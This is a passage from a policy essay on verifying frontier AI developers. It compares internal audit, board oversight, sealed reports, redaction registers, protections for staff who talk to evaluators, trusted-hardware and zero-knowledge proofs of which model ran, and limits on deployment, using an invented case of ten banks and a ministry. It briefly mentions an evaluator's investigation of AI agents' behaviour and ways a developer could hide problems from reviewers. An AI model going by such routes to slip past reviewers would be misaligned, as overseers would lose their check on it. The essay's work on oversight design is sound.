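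The card-payment rules transfer less well on intent, because people disagree about what an outside review is for, while everyone who handles card payments knows the purpose of encryption. Someone who wants a regulator to act on the findings will judge the same substitute differently from someone who wants to read the evidence.

### Auditors and directors inside the company

Six institutional substitutes come up most often.

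| Control | What it could repair | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Access | A chief auditor who reports to the board |
| Board committee or trust | Access, and some independence from managers | Directors or trustees |
| Full sealed report | Publication, in part, because officials can read what the public cannot | A regulator, a legislature or its audit office |
| Second reviewer, with security clearance if necessary | Independence | Someone the assessed organisation did not choose |
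| Public register of redactions | Publication, in part | The first reviewer or a regulator |
| Protected reporting by staff | Access | A person or body outside management |

Internal auditors check an organisation's own controls and report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how auditors at AI developers could examine models, the technical systems around them, or how the company makes decisions. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways round the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major release about every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model could be three releases behind before the next audit begins.

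Findings about decision-making stay valid longer and matter more for power. In the invented case, an internal auditor at the developer could check every month that only twelve people can change the ministry's system, which an outsider on a three-week visit could not do. Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee lead the audit and bring in outside specialists, because the company can then vary how much sensitive material each person sees.

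The European Code already requires developers to make someone responsible for telling the board whether risk management is adequate, but that person may be an employee. Internal audit is standard in banks and listed companies, but Gomez and colleagues found little sign that frontier developers get this kind of governance assurance, so there is little evidence that it works for them. Outsourcing internal audit can also go wrong, as it did at Enron, which handed much of the work to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited its accounts.

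Managers can also reorganise the staff who assess risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* described one such change in August 2026, though OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team. Managers would find it harder to reassign an auditor whom only the board can dismiss.

Boards have more authority than auditors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic intended the trust's members to have no financial stake in the company. However, in the best-known test of a board's authority, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within a week after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

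Internal audit and board oversight are much better suited to assessing a system's fragility than the developer's power over its customers. A developer's directors don't want its product to stop payments at ten banks, so their interests largely match the public's. But if the ministry can no longer manage without the developer, the directors may see that dependence as customer loyalty. Internal controls would improve the evidence on this dependence, but they can't replace a reviewer who has nothing to gain from it.

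### Sealed reports and second reviewers

A sealed report gives officials the full text of a review when the public gets an edited version. Illinois will require this for its audits, and the Digital Services Act already does for platforms. Officials may still be slow to act. The European Commission had the complete audit of AliExpress for about 20 months before it fined the company.

A sealed report also needs a recipient with the power to demand it, and some public bodies lack that power. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, works with Anthropic only by agreement. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes concern in the British government after the company withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

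The public can't see whether officials have read or understood a sealed report. The recipient could improve this with little effort by publishing a short statement to confirm that the report is complete and say whether the hidden evidence supports the public conclusion. In the invented case, the banking supervisor could do this for the banks, and the legislature's audit office could do it for the ministry.

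A second reviewer restores independence only if they gather some of their own evidence. Two reviewers who each have an independent 30% chance of missing a problem will both miss it 9% of the time, but if both rely on a file from which the developer omitted the problem, they will both miss it every time. Several British overseers with access to secrets made this mistake in the Agent X case when they relied on MI5's account. The card industry's rule about assessors should also apply here, so an evaluator that helped a developer design its monitoring should not certify it.

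### A public register of redactions

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face incident, opens by stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can learn a lot from this one sentence if they trust METR's judgement of what was important.

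A register would go further by listing each removal separately. An entry for the invented developer might record that it removed two pages on training methods to protect trade secrets, and that the reviewer's estimate of the developer's lead over rivals depends on those pages. The entry might also record that a regulator holds the original and that the redaction expires in 18 months. The developer could ask for an extension but would have to give a new reason.

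American courts have used a similar device since 1973. When somebody sues a federal agency for documents under freedom-of-information law, a judge can make the agency list what it is withholding and justify each item, and can read the documents in private to check. An AI register would also need somebody with the power to reject a bad reason. Otherwise, readers would see where the gaps are, but the company could keep them. No frontier developer appears to have accepted expiry dates for its redactions, so nobody knows how often developers would ask for extensions.

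### Staff who talk to reviewers

Employees can tell a reviewer which records to ask for and which official rules nobody follows, but whether they will depends on how employees who talk to reviewers are treated.

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the end of September 2026. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared such information with an outside AI safety organisation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

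All three dismissed employees dispute OpenAI's explanation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's account that OpenAI gave its reason only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni recalled being told in the exit call that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much talk with outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The stated reason for Wang's dismissal was opening an executive's email. Wang said that OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting work and that the IT department never acted on a request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, and said that dismissals like theirs would make colleagues afraid to speak.

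OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the three researchers broke policy more than once and the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. An internal memo said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

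Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for the dismissals. Those who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. According to NPR, OpenAI said it was still committed to using outside evaluators, and its November announcement of embedded assessments named METR as one of the four assessors. But the effect on the remaining staff would be hard to see from outside, because people who decide not to mention something to an evaluator leave no record of it.

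OpenAI's arrangements for staff who deal with evaluators therefore fail the card industry's test, even if every dismissal was justified. A working control would let someone outside management establish what had happened. The company and the evaluator could agree in writing what a liaison may discuss, and both keep a log of what the liaison shared. Before dismissing a liaison, the company would give its reasons in writing to an independent person with access to the log. That person could have checked Korbak's account and OpenAI's within days.

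The law offers only limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not give them the same protection for talking to a private evaluator. An engineer worried about the ministry's growing hold over claimants would also struggle to fit that concern within the law's definition of a catastrophic danger.

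### Proving which test ran

The simplest technical control is a secure room, where reviewers can read sensitive material but take nothing away. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators on site can see more, because physical security is stronger than any protection on remote access. A secure room guards well against theft, and would work for claimants' medical records as well as for model weights. But reviewers still depend on the company to supply the material. During their six days at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood team could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

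Trusted hardware offers a different solution. It lets a reviewer test a model without seeing it, and stops the developer from seeing the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version. Applied to the ministry's system, it would work like this:

1. The reviewer and a regulator agree on a test, such as 1,000 invented benefit claims.
2. A computer starts a sealed environment that its own operator cannot look into. The chip signs a record of the software it has loaded, using a key that nobody can extract.
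3. The developer and the reviewer check this signature. The developer then sends the model and the reviewer sends the test, both encrypted so that only the sealed environment can open them.
4. The software takes a fingerprint of each file (a short code that changes if anything in the file changes), runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the two fingerprints to the result, and the statement goes into a public log.
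6. When the ministry later uses the model in another sealed environment, the software refuses to start unless the fingerprint matches. Each answer can carry a signed record of the model that produced it.

In 2025 this was slow and expensive. The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Sealing raised the cost by a factor of about 2.2, but most of the cost came from using ordinary processors, which were 21.7 times as expensive for this work as a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a standard knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version. They expected suitable graphics chips to reduce the total overhead to about fivefold.

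*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of sealed graphics chips at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still named the restriction to a single chip as the central limitation, since the largest models need many. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described hardware that also encrypts the links between chips. Sealed tests of large models therefore look practical, though proving what happened during a whole training run is much harder.

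Evaluators have begun to use the method on commercial models. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot with Anthropic and the British institute; the pilot used an open-source model as a stand-in. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced "double-blind" evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the answers.

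Everyone involved still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, such hardware is also not designed to resist physical tampering, so a reviewer has to consider where the machine is. The Gemini tests ran on Google's cloud. A reviewer who suspected a developer of cheating would want the test to run in a building that neither the developer nor its parent company controlled.

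A zero-knowledge proof avoids reliance on the chip. It lets someone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing the secret data used in it. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the developer publishes a fingerprint of its model, the reviewer sends a question, and the developer returns an answer with a proof for each layer of the model. If the developer had secretly used a different model, the proofs would almost certainly fail.

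The difficulty is that these proofs can take a long time to compute. Wang projects that proving one pass through the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes, or two minutes on twelve graphics chips. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for one answer of 2,000 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system, but its proofs are larger and include some of the model's weights. A reviewer could use methods like these to spot-check a few answers, but not to check everything the ministry's system does.

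### What a proof leaves out

A signed result proves that a particular test ran on a particular model, but not that the test was adequate. If the 1,000 invented claims include no disabled claimants, the developer can pass without showing how the model handles such claimants. Someone still has to judge which test to use, and people know much less about testing for power than about testing for toxic language, which Schnabl and colleagues measured.

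A test of the model also leaves out facts about power outside the model, such as whether an official would dare to overrule it.

Signed records are more useful for checking who changed what. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies trusted hardware to public bodies that award grants. It cites a Microsoft service with a published policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. If every refusal at the ministry carried a signed record like this, an auditor could find each decision that came from an unapproved version. The records would be strong evidence on whether the developer can secretly change whom the ministry investigates, but they would not stop the ministry from approving a bad version.

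Fingerprints could also help with fragility. If all ten banks gave the supervisor their models' fingerprints, any matches would reveal a shared model. Different fingerprints would be very little proof that the models fail independently, because a trivial adjustment changes the whole fingerprint and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### Limits on the deployment itself

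The card industry's example of the isolated machine suggests another approach. When nobody can examine a risk properly, a regulator can make it smaller.

The simplest compensating control is a narrower release. If only three of the ten banks may use the system until all ten have held a joint exercise, a faulty update can stop payments at three banks at most, unless the other seven share another component with them. The supervisor can check this limit from the banks' contracts without seeing the model. Similarly, the ministry could use the system to flag claims for attention but not to refuse any.

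Approval could also expire. A regulator might approve one version for six months and require a fresh review before renewing it, much like the annual check on compensating controls. This works only if the regulator can realistically refuse. In the trial described earlier, 6,000 claimants would be waiting after 20 working days without the system, so a regulator would be likely to renew approval even if the review found serious problems.

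So expiry depends on what can be reversed. If the ministry kept enough trained staff to handle 300 of its 400 daily claims by hand, the backlog after those 20 days would be only 2,000 claims. Keeping those staff costs money, which removes some of the reason for buying the system. Some decisions, such as an airstrike, can't be reversed. The ministry can later pay a benefit it wrongly refused, but it can't give back the home a claimant lost in the meantime.

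A supplier of last resort would take over if the developer failed or withdrew. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has long had such a scheme, and used it to move customers to new suppliers when more than two dozen energy companies failed in 2021 and 2022. Bulb, the largest, had about 1.6 million customers, too many for another supplier to take on at short notice, so the government had to fund it through a special administration. A dominant AI developer would probably also have too many customers for another supplier to take on quickly.

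A replacement supplier could run a copy of the developer's own model, which the developer would have to deposit in advance. This would weaken the developer's threat to leave and so reduce its power over the ministry. It would not protect the banks against a fault in the model, because the copy would have the same fault. To guard against that, they would need a different model or a way of working without any model.

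### The test applied to ten banks and a ministry

| What the reviewer or the public cannot have | Is the reason legitimate? | Proposed substitute | Is it adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the developer's model | Yes, because of theft | Sealed tests in a building the developer does not control; logs and interviews on site | Yes for how the model behaves; the logs and interviews must cover who controls it |
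| Claimants' files | Yes, because of privacy | The legislature's audit office checks a random sample in a secure room and publishes totals | Yes |
| The names of the ten banks | Yes, because of security | The developer publishes the share of payments at risk; the supervisor gets the names | Yes |
| The size of the developer's private lead | For methods, but hardly for measurements | A sealed report to a regulator, a second reviewer and redactions that expire | Only if the regulator can demand the full text and act on it |
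| How often officials reverse refusals | No, because the reason is embarrassment | Internal audit | No |
| Results of a joint exercise that the banks never held | No, because the reason is poor planning | A limit of three banks until they hold one | As a temporary limit on harm, not as a substitute for the exercise |
| Details of secret investigations by the ministry | Sometimes | A cleared inspector who reads original records, a sealed report to the legislature and approval that expires | Partly, since the public must trust people it cannot check |

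Supporters of the four main positions have not assessed this list, but their arguments imply different answers. Those who want independent auditors would accept secure rooms, sealed tests and a full report that only the board and officials can read, as long as the auditor has seen the evidence. They would reject internal audit alone, or sealed tests without access to staff and records, as insufficient.

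Developers who prefer to set their own terms would accept internal audit, board oversight and a reviewer's general statement about redactions. The British parliamentary committee's request for a confidential copy of METR's report tests whether Anthropic will also accept giving a legislature a sealed report. Developers are likely to resist expiry dates, since information may still be a trade secret after the date passes.

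Supporters of public authority consider most of these controls inadequate as long as the company can withdraw them. They would accept sealed reports, inspectors with security clearance and limits on deployment if the law required them.

People who put public evidence first would value the register of redactions, the random sample and the public log of signed results, because outsiders can read all three. They would object most to the sealed report, because the public would have to take its verdict on trust. They would also be dissatisfied with a signed test score until researchers knew what the test measured.
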